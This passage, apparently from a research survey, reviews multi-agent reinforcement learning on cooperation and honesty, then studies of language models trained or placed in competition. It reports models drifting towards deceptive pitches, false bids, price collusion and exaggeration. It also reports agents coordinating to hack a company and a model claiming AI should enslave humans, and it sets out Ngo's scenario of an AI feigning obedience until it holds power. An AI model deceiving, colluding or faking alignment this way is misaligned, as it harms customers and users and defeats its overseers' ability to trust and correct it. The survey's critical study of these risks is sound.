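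s rᵢ + [(1 − s)/(n − 1)] Σ rⱼ,

where the sum runs over the other agents. With two agents and s = 0.6, donating changes the donor's reward by −0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.02, so it just pays. Biologists use the same condition for altruism between relatives. Hamilton's rule says that natural selection favours a costly act of help when rb > c, where r is how closely the two animals are related. A shared reward does the work of kinship between agents that have no common descent.

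These conditions show when cooperation can last, but learners may still fail to find it, and ordinary learners often reach mutual defection instead. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (2026) points out that an infinitely repeated game has a continuum of Nash equilibria, and that the theorem establishing this does not show which one players will reach.

### Cooperation from the game's own rewards

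Reputation can get learners out of mutual defection without any bonus for cooperating. In *Learning to cooperate with emergent reputation via multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Song, Huang and colleagues (2026) had ten agents play donation games in randomly drawn pairs. Each agent kept a score between −1 and 1 for every other agent. It updated each score using its own last two encounters with that agent and gossip (scores passed on by its neighbours in a network). The researchers did not specify what a high score meant or which actions deserved one. The agents learned both from the points they earned.

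When donors gave up 0.1 to give the recipient 0.5, agents using a standard learning algorithm without reputations ended up defecting, while agents with reputations cooperated at a high rate. Cooperation dropped sharply without gossip. It never developed without direct experience, because the reputation scores then had no connection to how anyone had behaved. In a more complex coin-collecting game, reputation helped only moderately.

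This is close to cooperation from the rules of the game alone, but the designers added a training term that pulls each agent's opinions towards the average of its neighbours' opinions. The agents also pass on the same scores that they use themselves, so they cannot lie about each other. When two agents in the population cooperated with everyone, a trained agent cooperated slightly less with those two than with agents whose cooperation was conditional. It did not exploit them fully, because its bad reputation would have spread to the others.

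The evidence on whether choosing partners leads to cooperation is mixed. *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection* (2026) cites experiments in which selfish learners came to cooperate once they could learn whom to play with. They adopted "out-for-tat", leaving a partner that defects. But in some experiments in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation* (2026), mutual cooperation remained uncommon even when agents could choose partners. Other agents avoided defectors, so a defector played only with the partner it had selected and had to learn to exploit just that one. Cooperators had to learn to protect themselves against many different agents, which took longer.

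### Rewards shared only during training

In *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences* (2020), Baker, who also led the hide-and-seek paper, changed agents' rewards during training and then removed the change. In each training episode, agents were placed in random groups and shared rewards with their group members to random degrees. An agent might value its partner's points almost as much as its own in one episode and not at all in the next. Each agent received only a noisy reading of these relationships, so if it could not tell whether its partner was a friend, it had to judge by the partner's behaviour, as reciprocity requires.

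Baker then tested the agents in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma with no sharing and no noise. Each player earned 2 a round if both cooperated and 0 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector earned 4 and the cooperator lost 2. Over ten rounds against tit-for-tat, steady cooperation earns 20 points and constant defection earns 4. Agents trained selfishly still learned to always defect against each other. Agents trained with uncertain relationships learned to cooperate with each other, and they defected more against a player that always defected than against one that always cooperated. Reciprocity never emerged when agents shared rewards equally within teams and knew exactly who their teammates were.

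In a three-player version, an agent that had only watched a player also usually cooperated with it if it had cooperated with others and defected if it had defected against them. Agents were less reliable at remembering over several rounds which players had earned their trust.

In the test, these agents gained nothing from a partner's points. They used reciprocity as a learned skill to raise their own scores, so the results are not evidence of goodwill. Weis and colleagues' agents also came to cooperate, and they too needed uncertainty about whom they were facing.

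### Fairness written into the reward

Designers can also give agents a permanent motive to care about how others do. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, used a formula from behavioural economics. If agent i earns rᵢ in a group of N, its reward for learning is

rᵢ − [α/(N − 1)] Σ max(rⱼ − rᵢ, 0) − [β/(N − 1)] Σ max(rᵢ − rⱼ, 0).

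The number α sets how much the agent dislikes being behind, and β sets how much it dislikes being ahead. The researchers compare these dislikes to envy and guilt, respectively. Suppose one of five agents has 10 points and the others have 6 each. With α at 5, an envious agent with 6 points loses 5 × 4/4 = 5 points. With β at 0.05, a guilty leader loses 0.05 × 16/4 = 0.2 points. In the experiments, the agents compared running totals of recent rewards because they earned points at different times.

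Guilt helped in Cleanup, a game where apples grow only if someone spends time cleaning a river. Ordinary learners failed to keep the apples growing, but in groups of five agents with guilt, two consistently cleaned. Envy did not help, since punishing a player that does not clean gives no agent a direct reason to clean.

Envy worked better in Harvest, where players can destroy the supply by picking too many apples. A player could fire a beam that fined its target 50 points, but lost 1 point itself for doing so. One envious agent in five was enough to deter overharvesting, although the group lost a large part of its gains to fines. Guilty agents had to make up most of the group to be effective, because selfish players could exploit them.

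The same envy that protected a shared resource also produced spite in a two-player game. Envious agents pressed a button that removed a richer player's apples, even though they gained no apples by doing so. They did this because their reward made them care about relative payoff whenever they were behind.

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that could see all punishments and learned from them which behaviour the group approved of. The designers gave the agents a motivation to punish as the group did, but did not specify what to punish. Norms emerged, and the researchers studied when these norms benefited the group.

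Built-in incentives can fail when the size of the payoffs changes. To address this, Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards*, had agents exchange rewards in proportion to the differences between their rewards. An agent that does at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. A neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported one. The first agent adds this difference to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts it from its own.

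Suppose two agents each get −1 when they both cooperate, and an agent gets 0 by defecting against a cooperator that has averaged −3. The difference is −3, so after the exchange the defector has −3 and the cooperator has 0. Defecting is now worse than cooperating, even if all the payoffs are multiplied by ten. In the researchers' prisoner's dilemma, aversion to inequality failed to produce cooperation at either of two payoff scales, while the exchange worked at both. The method assumes that every agent takes part, which a designer can't count on when rivals built some of them.

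### When honesty pays

Honesty needs a separate explanation, because the agents in most of these experiments could not lie. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* explains why a benefit to the group is not enough to keep animals honest. If every animal threatens only when it means to attack, and all others retreat from a threat, a cheat that always threatens wins every contest. Its descendants spread even though the group would do better without them.

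Kinship can protect honest signals from such cheats. *Conflict of interest and signal interference lead to the breakdown of honest signaling* (Popat, Pollitt and colleagues, 2015) tested this with evolving bacteria and found that signalling broke down when the bacteria were less closely related. Punishment can also protect honest signals. *Social structure, opportunistic punishment and the evolution of honest signaling* (Clark and Kimbrough, 2017) simulated a society modelled on social insects. Deception persisted under milder punishment, but severe punishment eventually eliminated it, even though agents punished opportunistically rather than for the good of others.

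Learning agents can sometimes help each other without signals. In the Sir Philip Sidney game, a donor has water and a partner who may be thirsty. The donor survives with probability 1 if it keeps the water and U if it gives the water away. A thirsty partner survives only if it gets the water. Each player's reward is its own chance of survival plus r times the other's, where r is their relatedness. The donor should therefore give water to a thirsty partner if U + r > 1. If U is 0.8, a donor with r = 0.5 gives the water, because 1.3 is more than 1, but an unrelated donor keeps it.

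The biologist John Maynard Smith designed the Sir Philip Sidney game to show how honest begging could evolve. In *Maynard Smith revisited*, Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2025) found that learning agents mostly settled on giving without any signal. This is weak evidence against honest signalling, because the partner in the cases they present is either always thirsty or never thirsty, so a signal would add no information. It is also weak evidence that unrelated agents would be generous, because the giving depends on the relatedness term in the reward.

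### Whether honesty would extend to people

Richard Ngo starts from the idea that competition with other people may have driven much of humans' capacity to deceive and manipulate. But honesty also arose among competing humans. If multi-agent selection produced both, we can't tell from human history alone whether AI agents trained together would be more deceptive than a system trained alone to please human raters.

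The main objection is that honesty in humans depended on conditions that AI systems do not face. Honest humans belonged to groups that benefited when members could make believable commitments and when lying harmed the liar. An AI that learns from people who barely adapt to it faces no comparable pressure, so deceiving them may work better. Training many AIs together could restore the pressure, but it would favour honesty towards other AIs.

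An example from the biologist J. B. S. Haldane shows how quickly the kinship part of this pressure weakens. In it, a rare gene makes its carrier jump into a river to save a drowning child, with a one-in-ten chance of dying. On average, one copy of the gene is lost for every ten rescues. If the children are the rescuers' own, half of them carry the gene, so ten rescues save five copies. Ten rescues save 2.5 copies if the children are nephews or nieces, 1.25 if they are first cousins, and about 0.6 if they are first cousins once removed, so in that last case the gene declines. An AI shares no genes with people, so by this arithmetic it has no reason to take risks for a person.

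Kinship is not the only route to honesty, however, as Clark and Kimbrough's punishers show. The other routes require someone to detect a lie and make the liar worse off. People can do this to an AI in training if they check its statements against the facts. But they cannot punish lies they miss, so the AI might learn to avoid only the lies that people can catch. The objection is therefore strongest for AIs that learn mainly from other AIs, or that deceive too well for people to catch.

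### Hendrycks's argument, mechanism by mechanism

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, extends the objection from honesty to altruism in general. He expects companies and armies to keep copying whichever AIs compete best, so that natural selection shapes AI more than its designers' intentions do. He defines selfishness by behaviour, so an AI can be selfish without having selfish intentions. He argues that the mechanisms that made animals and humans altruistic would at best make AIs help one another.

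**Direct reciprocity.** Hendrycks argues that AIs would return favours only while people had something to offer. Humans rarely cooperate with ravens, and far more capable AIs would have as little reason to cooperate with humans. In the condition wb > c, he expects b, the benefit from people, to shrink. But c, the cost of helping, might shrink too, because helping a person could take very little of a powerful AI's time. People can also offer more than their labour while they control computing power and decide which systems keep running. Reciprocity could therefore last longer than he suggests, though it wouldn't protect people once they lost that control.

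**Reputation.** Hendrycks's argument is weaker here, because onlookers may still protect a victim that cannot retaliate. Song and colleagues' agent mostly cooperated even with partners that never punished anyone, because other agents would have heard about its defections. People could benefit in the same way if AIs judged each other by how they treated people. But a community of AIs might just as well develop a norm that ignores people, and Hendrycks gives good reasons to expect AIs to be more useful to each other than people are to them.

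Under Hamilton's rule, kin selection favours helping a relative when the ratio of cost to benefit is less than their relatedness. Hendrycks reverses the inequality, but his conclusion does not depend on it. People and AIs have no close kinship, while copies of one AI are nearly identical, so kin selection would favour loyalty among the copies. A designer can still create a substitute for kinship by making an AI's reward depend on how well people do. Hendrycks would reply that less scrupulous designers will build AIs without this handicap. Results from Harvest and Cleanup support him, because selfish players exploited the agents that felt guilt unless most of the group felt it.

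**Group selection.** Groups of cooperators can outcompete other groups, but Hendrycks argues that groups of AIs would do better without people unless people added something. The capture-the-flag tournament fits this argument. Teams of a human and an agent rarely beat teams of two agents, so selection between teams would have favoured replacing the human. The result could differ in work where people contribute knowledge or authority that AIs lack, or where the rules require a person on every team.

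**Commerce.** In lecture slides with the same title, Hendrycks adds that trade rewards cooperation between strangers, but that more advanced AIs would gain less from trading with people. Economists would object that even someone who is better at everything can gain from trade, because time spent on one task can't be spent on another. That objection is weaker for an AI that can cheaply run more copies of itself.

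More intelligent AIs might discover that they ought to treat people well. Hendrycks notes that this would guarantee safety only if moral truths exist and can be discovered, those truths favour humans, and AIs act on them. He considers it reckless to rely on all three conditions. A utilitarian AI, for example, might conclude that replacing people with digital minds would create more pleasure. This is a good argument against complacency, but it does not show that selfish AI is likely, because an AI could care about people without deducing that it should.

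Hendrycks argues convincingly that evolution would not automatically make AIs kind to people. His stronger claim, that selection will favour selfish AIs, depends on how much control people keep over what gets selected. He considers incentives, artificial consciences and institutions more promising than the biological mechanisms. The experiments with shared rewards, guilt and punishment are small versions of these remedies, and they worked when the designers controlled how all or most of the agents learned.

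### Teammates and outsiders

The training that taught Baker's agents reciprocity also taught them to exclude others. In Oasis, a simulated world with realistic physics, three agents can attack each other and need food to survive, but there is only enough for two. Each agent earns 1 point for every step it stays alive and loses many points when it dies. When agents trained selfishly, deaths were spread fairly evenly among the three. Agents trained with uncertain shared rewards died less often and earned more on average, but one agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode. The other two had formed an alliance and mostly kept the third away from the food.

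Some tests of cooperation deliberately include outsiders. Melting Pot, a DeepMind benchmark, measures how well agents deal with partners they did not meet in training. One of the games that Guo and colleagues adapted from it has rooms of apples with two entrances each, so two agents have to work together to keep everyone else out. A high cooperation score in such a game also measures how well the agents exclude others.

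Deployed AI agents have also cooperated against outsiders. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a swarm of OpenAI agents that secretly coordinated to hack another company. An agent can be a reliable teammate to other agents and still be dangerous to people. Baker's allied agents had a reason to keep each other alive because each was better off with a partner. People would have that protection only if, in training, the agent's reward depended on how they fared or it needed their help to succeed.

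## Language models trained to compete

Most of the agents described so far began with random networks and learned only what their games rewarded. Training a chatbot to compete shows how competitive pressure affects an agent that its makers have already trained to be helpful and honest.

Experiments in which language models compete can show different things depending on what the competition changes. If researchers use contest results to train a model's weights, the numbers that make up its network, the change stays with the model in every later task. If an agent only rewrites its own instructions after a contest, its weights stay the same, and deleting the instructions undoes the change. If researchers enter a finished model in a contest without changing it, they learn how it already behaves under pressure.

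### Tuning on an audience's choices

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, fine-tuned two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles, with instructions to stay truthful. For each item, a model wrote two versions, and 20 readers, simulated by GPT-4o-mini with different biographies, chose between them. Training then made the model more likely to write the version the majority preferred. In a variant of the method, the model also learned to predict the reasons readers gave.

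The paper's summary reports a harm alongside each competitive gain. A 6.3% rise in sales came with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, a 7.5% rise in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour.

The gains in these figures are percentage points above an even split against the untrained model, so 6.3% more sales means readers chose the trained model's pitch 56.3% of the time. The harms are relative increases, mostly from low starting rates. The pair of sales figures also combines results from two training methods, and the election figures combine results from two models. The table groups the results by model and method.

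| Task | Model and training | Contests won against the untrained model | Harm | Rate before | Rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama, choices only | 56.3% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Sales | Llama, choices and reasons | 55.9% | Misrepresenting the product | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Llama, choices and reasons | 54.9% | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen, choices only | 52.4% | Disinformation | 5.7% | 7.0% |
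| Elections | Qwen, choices only | 52.4% | Populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 30.0% |
| Social media | Qwen, choices and reasons | 57.5% | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama, choices and reasons | 52.4% | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing is weak evidence because it amounts to about three more misleading pitches across 1,024 products. El and Zou ran their judge, GPT-4o, three times, and in two runs the trained and untrained models had the same rate. Qwen's social media result is much stronger because posts containing disinformation rose from about 17 to 49 in 1,024, and the count barely varied between runs. One post raised a bombing's reported death toll from "at least 78" to 80. Llama's posts on the same task also became more popular, but its disinformation fell.

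The results also depend on the readers. When El and Zou described the readers by age, income and similar attributes instead of biographies, misrepresentation in sales still rose by 18.0% on average and populism by 19.3%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell by 5.7%. The gain in persuasiveness extended to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%).

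It is less clear that competition caused the harms. In training, each model competed only against another version of its own text and went through the data once, so no arms race could develop. A model trained to earn high ratings from the same readers, with no second pitch to beat, might also have learned to embellish. The study does show that readers who can't check claims sometimes reward false ones, and that training on their choices can teach a model to make them. El and Zou suggest that real users might reduce the problem, because they can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrications.

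### Persuaders trained against navigators

*CONSCIENTIA* (Sinha, Das and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to an autocurriculum because it trains both sides repeatedly. It put 150 navigators and 100 persuaders in a simplified New York City. The navigators try to reach a destination without passing advertising billboards, while the persuaders try to talk them into routes that pass one. Agents cannot see which side another agent is on. All agents started as copies of Qwen3-4B. In each of ten generations, the researchers labelled examples of earlier behaviour as desirable or undesirable, trained the agents on them, and ran the simulation again.

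The share of navigators that reached their destination rose from 46.0% to 57.3%, though not steadily. The share that passed a billboard never fell below 70.7%. Navigators rejected more than 90% of direct suggestions to visit a billboard, so the persuaders seem to have succeeded mainly through indirect or delayed influence. Some navigators may also have passed a billboard by accident, because the measure counts every visit.

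The experiment showed little sign of escalation, though both sides could adapt. The persuaders' influence fell slightly in the better generations, and Sinha and colleagues describe the strategic behaviour that emerged as limited. The experiment also does not show the persuaders becoming less honest, because the designers had told them to manipulate.

It does give a reason for caution about using models as judges. Three language models rated samples of the navigators' journeys. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, their agreement was 0.65 on whether a navigator was pursuing its goal, but only 0.20 on whether it had resisted manipulation.

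### Bidders that rewrite their own instructions

In *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026), agents revise their strategies in words while the models' weights stay fixed. Two agents bid for a contract. Each knows its own true costs and abilities, but the client sees only what the bidders write. In one of the 50 scenarios, the client wants an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. One bidder needs 21 days and the other charges at least $6,500, so neither can honestly promise what the client wants. After a session, an agent learns whether it won, reflects on why, and rewrites its strategy.

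The researchers tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4, Kimi-K2, Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek-V3.2. The table gives the range across the six models.

| Measure | Deception not mentioned: before | After | Deception allowed: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with at least one falsehood | 84–94% | 90–98% | 90–98% | 90–98% |
| False claims per session | 3.0–3.6 | 3.4–3.9 | 3.2–3.9 | 3.7–3.9 |
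| Contracts won | 2–10% | 20–48% | 0–12% | 24–56% |

Ying and colleagues conclude that competition makes self-revising agents drift towards deception, but in their results the agents were deceptive from the start and became only slightly more so, while winning far more often. At least 84% of sessions already contained a falsehood, so the rate had little room to rise. The agents also revised their strategies only once. The paper calls deception an evolutionarily stable strategy, but testing that would take many rounds in which rare honest bidders could spread.

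The increase in contracts won is also hard to interpret. In the single-round tests that supply the "before" figures, the two bidders' win rates add up to at most 16%, even though the client is told to name a winner.

GPT-4o played both the client and the auditor that looked for falsehoods. Two human experts reviewed 50 sessions and agreed with its choice of winner 96% of the time. They also agreed closely with it on which turns were deceptive. Checking a bid against a written profile is easier than judging manipulation, so using a model as judge may matter less here than the design of the contest. The client never finds out whether the winner can deliver, so a bidder loses nothing by making a false promise. The contest has none of the pressures that can sustain honesty, such as reputation or punishment.

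Some agents received advice to win without lying. They did well, and Gemini won every contract. But around 40% of Gemini's and Kimi's turns still contained a falsehood, so these results are poor evidence about how an honest bidder would do.

### Contests between finished models

Two further studies tested models without changing their weights or strategies. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) studied Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents, usually four, run vending machines at the same location for a year. Each agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day and aims to maximise its own profit. The agents can email one another and trade goods. Their instructions neither encourage nor forbid deception.

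Across 20 runs with 13 advanced models, the agents sent each other 2,583 emails. Li and colleagues classed 12.6% as misaligned because they contained a false factual claim, manipulation, a threat or a proposal to collude. Repeating the analysis with judges from two other model families gave 11.5% and 10.4%. About 65% of the misaligned emails made false claims, which the researchers could check against the simulation's records, and about 21% involved collusion. In one email, Claude Opus 4.6 suggested to a rival that they both charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. Under such an agreement, competitors cooperate at their customers' expense, much as Baker's agents formed alliances against a third agent.

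Agents can make false claims without intending to deceive. Li and colleagues examined summaries of the agents' reasoning and found explicit misaligned intent behind 33 of 218 flagged emails, mostly in cases of collusion. Their main judge found no such intent behind the 131 false factual claims it could check this way. Another 69 emails looked harmless, but the summaries showed the agent knowingly misrepresenting something. These counts are minimums because a summary can omit a motive. Still, many false claims look like carelessness. Of the agents' 137 false statements about payments, 73% came within a simulated day after the agent had read the account ledger.

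More capable models were no more or less likely to send misaligned emails. Across twelve models, ranked by their profit when running a business alone, the correlation between rank and misalignment was −0.07. Stronger models did not single out weaker ones either. Twelve models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but the result does not suggest that capable models are especially prone to exploiting others.

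Circumstances had more effect. The odds of a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high if the recipient had recently sent one. They were 1.58 times as high when the sender was low on stock, though this estimate was smaller with the other two judges. The effect of low stock resembles that of scarce apples in Gathering. The odds fell by about 10% for every 30 days of the simulated year.

The study doesn't show that competition caused the 12.6%, because its main comparison with models operating alone covers profit and survival, not honesty. Competing agents earned $1,447 on average, compared with $3,076 for the same models alone.

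*The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared the same models with and without competitive pressure. Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok-4 and Claude Opus 4 discussed a question over several rounds. In the competitive version, their instructions added that only one could win and that the loser would be "removed from the platform". A judge model scored each contribution for flattery, inflammatory language, exaggeration and attacks on other debaters, which together make up an "over-competition" score. In some debates, a fair judge also commented on the quality of the proposals after each round.

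| Task | Measure | Ordinary debate | Competitive debate | Competitive debate with a fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | Correct answers | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Factual questions | Over-competition | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Open research questions | Factual support, from 0 to 1 | 0.28 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Open research questions | Over-competition | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays | Factual support, from 0 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.36 |
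| Persuasive essays | Over-competition | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

Competition affected the models most when they debated questions with no correct answer. They exaggerated and attacked each other more, and web evidence supported fewer of their claims. A fair judge partly reversed both changes but halved the share of correct answers on factual questions. Ma and colleagues suggest that the judge's comments made the debaters converge too early and discouraged the speculative answers that a difficult search may need. A biased judge, which favoured particular debaters whatever they wrote, led to more flattery.

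The competitive instructions introduced both rivalry and a threat of removal, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. The models may also have been acting out a familiar kind of story. A better test of ordinary competition would give the winner a small bonus and remove no one.

### Self-play that makes models safer

Competition can also train a model to behave more like an assistant. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduced Self-RedTeam, in which one model alternates between an attacker that writes requests designed to draw out a harmful answer and a defender that responds to them. A separate model scores this zero-sum game. A defender could win by refusing everything, so the attacker also disguises harmless requests as dangerous ones, and the defender loses points for refusing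 those.

The researchers prove that a defender at a Nash equilibrium of the basic game responds safely to every possible request. Refusing always scores zero, so the defender must average at least zero at equilibrium. If some request led to a response with a negative score, the attacker could do better by switching to that request, and the pair would not be at equilibrium. The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the model that defines "safe", and real training approaches an equilibrium but may not reach it.

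Self-play worked better than training against a fixed set of attacks. On one set of disguised harmful requests, Qwen2.5-14B gave harmful answers 74.2% of the time before the extra training, 50.5% after training on fixed attacks and 37.2% after self-play. It still answered 96.9% of disguised harmless requests, down from 99.2%. Self-play also produced more varied attacks. An attacker trained against a defender that never changed used one tactic in 86.3% of its attempts, while the self-play attacker used no tactic in more than 30% of its attempts.

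The main side effect was on ordinary conversation, where Qwen's win rate against GPT-4o fell from 36.9% to 21.0% after self-play. Mixing in ordinary training examples raised it to 38.1%. Training on fixed attacks caused a similar fall, to 22.5%, so self-play is probably not the cause. The safety tests count harmful answers and refusals and do not measure honesty. The evaluation also included TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, but a model can answer such questions correctly and still mislead a user when it has something to gain.

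This result shows that competition need not turn an assistant into a competitor. The network spent half its turns learning to outwit a defender, yet it became safer when people's requests put it in the defender's role. The game's designers rewarded the defender for the conduct they wanted, whereas the readers in El and Zou's study rewarded whatever persuaded them. But the same network still has the attacker's skills, and the instructions determine which role it plays.

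### Games and self-set problems

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used self-play to improve language models' reasoning, training them on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation game. One network plays both sides, so its rewards always add up to zero, and a player with a built-in advantage would seem to be playing well. *SPIRAL* corrects for this by subtracting the average result for that game and role from each result. If the first player averages 0.2 in tic-tac-toe, its wins count as 0.8 and its draws as −0.2. Without this correction, the models stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 training steps.

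Training on the three games raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge from 34.0% to 44.5%. Training it instead to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised the score to only 39.7%. The language model gained a skill that was useful far outside its games, unlike the hide-and-seek agents, whose skills barely transferred. It probably had much of this ability already, since its original training covered mathematics, and the games taught it to use habits such as working through cases and calculating expected values.

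Training on poker alone produces most of the gain, raising the average to 43.4%. Equilibrium play in Kuhn poker includes bluffing, so this was a good opportunity to test whether a model that learns to bluff becomes less honest with users. Liu and colleagues tested reasoning and seven unfamiliar games, but not honesty.

*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the opponent with a problem-setter. One model writes small programming problems and then solves them, and a computer runs the code to check the answers. If the solver succeeds in a share s of its attempts, the problem-setter's reward is 1 − s, except that it gets nothing when the solver always fails. A problem solved in two of eight attempts earns 0.75, and one solved once earns 0.875. The problem-setter therefore does best by finding the hardest problems that the solver can still sometimes solve. Without any outside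 problems, the method raised the average mathematics scores of two 7-billion-parameter models by 10.9 and 15.2 points.

Zhao and colleagues also report that Llama-3.1-8B occasionally wrote worrying passages in its reasoning, which they call an "uh-oh moment". These passages are a reason to monitor such training, but they are weak evidence about competition, because the model was not trying to beat a rival and might have produced similar passages after other kinds of training. A follow-up, *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (2025), examined whether the method teaches new reasoning and how problem difficulty changes. Its research questions did not include honesty or safety.

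These experiments provide little evidence about self-play in the training of the most advanced models. The models the researchers trained had at most 14 billion parameters. The leading commercial models appeared only as bidders, vendors and debaters, and their behaviour in those roles can't show whether their developers trained them with self-play.

### Whether the changes spread

A model that exaggerates in a sales contest is more concerning if it also becomes less honest in other tasks. El and Zou tested for each harm only in the task the model had trained on, so their results cannot show whether Llama's sales training affected its answers to other questions.

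Ying and colleagues tested whether strategies that agents had developed in one bidding scenario worked in nine others. Gemini and Qwen won every new contract after advice to deceive, while Qwen won 67% after advice to be honest. The researchers describe deception as a transferable "meta-skill", but they tested it only in bidding contests where the instructions allowed deception. A written strategy of promising whatever the client wants will naturally work on other clients who can't check.

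Ma and colleagues questioned their debaters after the contest. Even those told that they had lost praised the other participants more than 90% of the time. Among the winners, Gemini was the exception, criticising its rivals in 59.6% of cases. The general praise suggests that most of the hostility was specific to the debate, as one would expect when the models' weights have not changed. But polite answers to a questionnaire are weak evidence, and across ten models, those that competed hardest tended to be less kind afterwards.

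An experiment without competition suggests that training a language model on a narrow task can also change its behaviour on unrelated ones. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) describes how Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to write insecure code. The rate of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 0% to about 20%, and some answers asserted that AI should enslave humans. One proposed explanation is that a language model maintains a "character", and training on one kind of bad behaviour can shift the whole character.

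If that explanation is right, training on deceptive sales pitches could make a model less honest in general. But Betley and colleagues trained directly on bad behaviour. In El and Zou's study, more than 97% of the models' pitches passed the check for misrepresentation, even after training, and so few false pitches might not have this effect at all. To find out, researchers could train one copy of Llama on the pitches that readers preferred and another on pitches chosen at random, then ask both to report mistakes in their own work on an unrelated task.

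## Would competitive motives outlast the game?

In *Multi-agent safety* (2020), Richard Ngo explained how competition could give an AI dangerous motives that later training would not remove. The argument concerns a general AI that first learns among other agents in a large simulated world, and whose developers then train it briefly for real work. It has four premises:

1. The AI's general abilities come mostly from competing and cooperating with other agents, more than from the particular reward its designers chose.
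2. Some behaviours, such as gathering resources and building coalitions, help in almost every situation it meets.
3. Training reinforces these behaviours so often that they harden into motives.
4. A short period of later training does not remove these motives.

Ngo imagines an agent that has come to value amassing resources. Its developers then train it to be a chief executive who does not hoard them. The agent might lose its old goal, or it might realise that the best way to amass resources in the long run is to feign obedience until it has more power. In either case, it looks like a good chief executive. Ngo considers feigned obedience more likely because it takes only one more inference, whereas losing the goal means undoing what a very long period of training reinforced.

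The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already argued that an agent with almost any goal has a reason to acquire resources. Ngo instead describes how training gives an agent its goals, so the agent might want resources even when they serve no other purpose.

Jeff Clune's *AI-GAs* (2019), which proposes letting algorithms design both the learners and the worlds they learn in, warns about worlds "red in tooth and claw", Tennyson's phrase for the violence of nature. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) studied the safety of open-ended training, which keeps producing new challenges instead of working towards a fixed task. They argued that its incentives depend on the reward function in complex, hard-to-predict ways. A designer could therefore choose a harmless reward, such as points for finding food, and still not know what behaviour it will encourage.

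### Where general ability comes from

In Ngo's example, agents rewarded for gathering virtual food might work out the physics of their world, invent ways to communicate or form coalitions. Their designers would care much more about those skills than about the food. Hide-and-seek is a small-scale case of this. Its agents' skills barely transferred, though, so it is better evidence that rivalry produces unrewarded behaviour than that it produces general ability.

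Ngo's main evidence for general ability is human evolution. Our ancestors did almost none of today's jobs, yet people can learn them in a few years. This shows that the route is possible, but AI developers have since found another. Language models became general by imitating human writing, so the premise about rivalry is false for the leading systems of 2026. It could still hold for agents that learn only from experience, like those David Silver's company plans to build, if their worlds contain rivals.

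The rest of the argument does not depend entirely on rivalry. Ngo notes that a complex environment could play the same role for a single agent. He expects most ways of building general AI to combine long general training with a short specialised stage. In 2020 he thought GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, came closest to this pattern, though he was unsure whether it was useful to describe the model as having motivations.

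### How unrewarded habits spread

The premise that some behaviours help almost everywhere explains how agents could acquire habits that no designer rewarded. The Price equation, from evolutionary biology, makes this precise. Let z measure how strongly each variant in a population shows a trait, and let w be the variant's success. If variants pass the trait on unchanged, its average changes by

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄,

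where Cov(w, z) is the covariance of success with the trait and w̄ is average success.

Suppose an agent grabs spare resources at the start of half its games. It wins 60% of those games and 40% of the rest, and earns reward only for winning. Its average win rate is 0.5, and the covariance between grabbing and winning is 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.05. If each way of playing becomes more common in proportion to its success, grabbing rises by 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, from 50% of games to 60%. After another round it reaches 69%. Grabbing would spread just as fast if it caused none of the wins and the agent merely tended to grab in games that it played well for other reasons.

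*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates the effect in a policy simple enough to write out as a table. The reward depended on a hidden quality of each action. Each action also had a trait that was correlated with this quality but did not affect the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, and the curve predicted by the Price equation overlapped the observed one.

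The paper also points out that a trait can't become more or less common if no action displays it. So training on Go, for example, cannot directly reinforce hoarding money or forming coalitions, because a Go program can do neither. Ngo's premise is plausible for worlds with many agents, scarce resources and the chance to store or share them, but much less so for the games in which self-play has been most successful.

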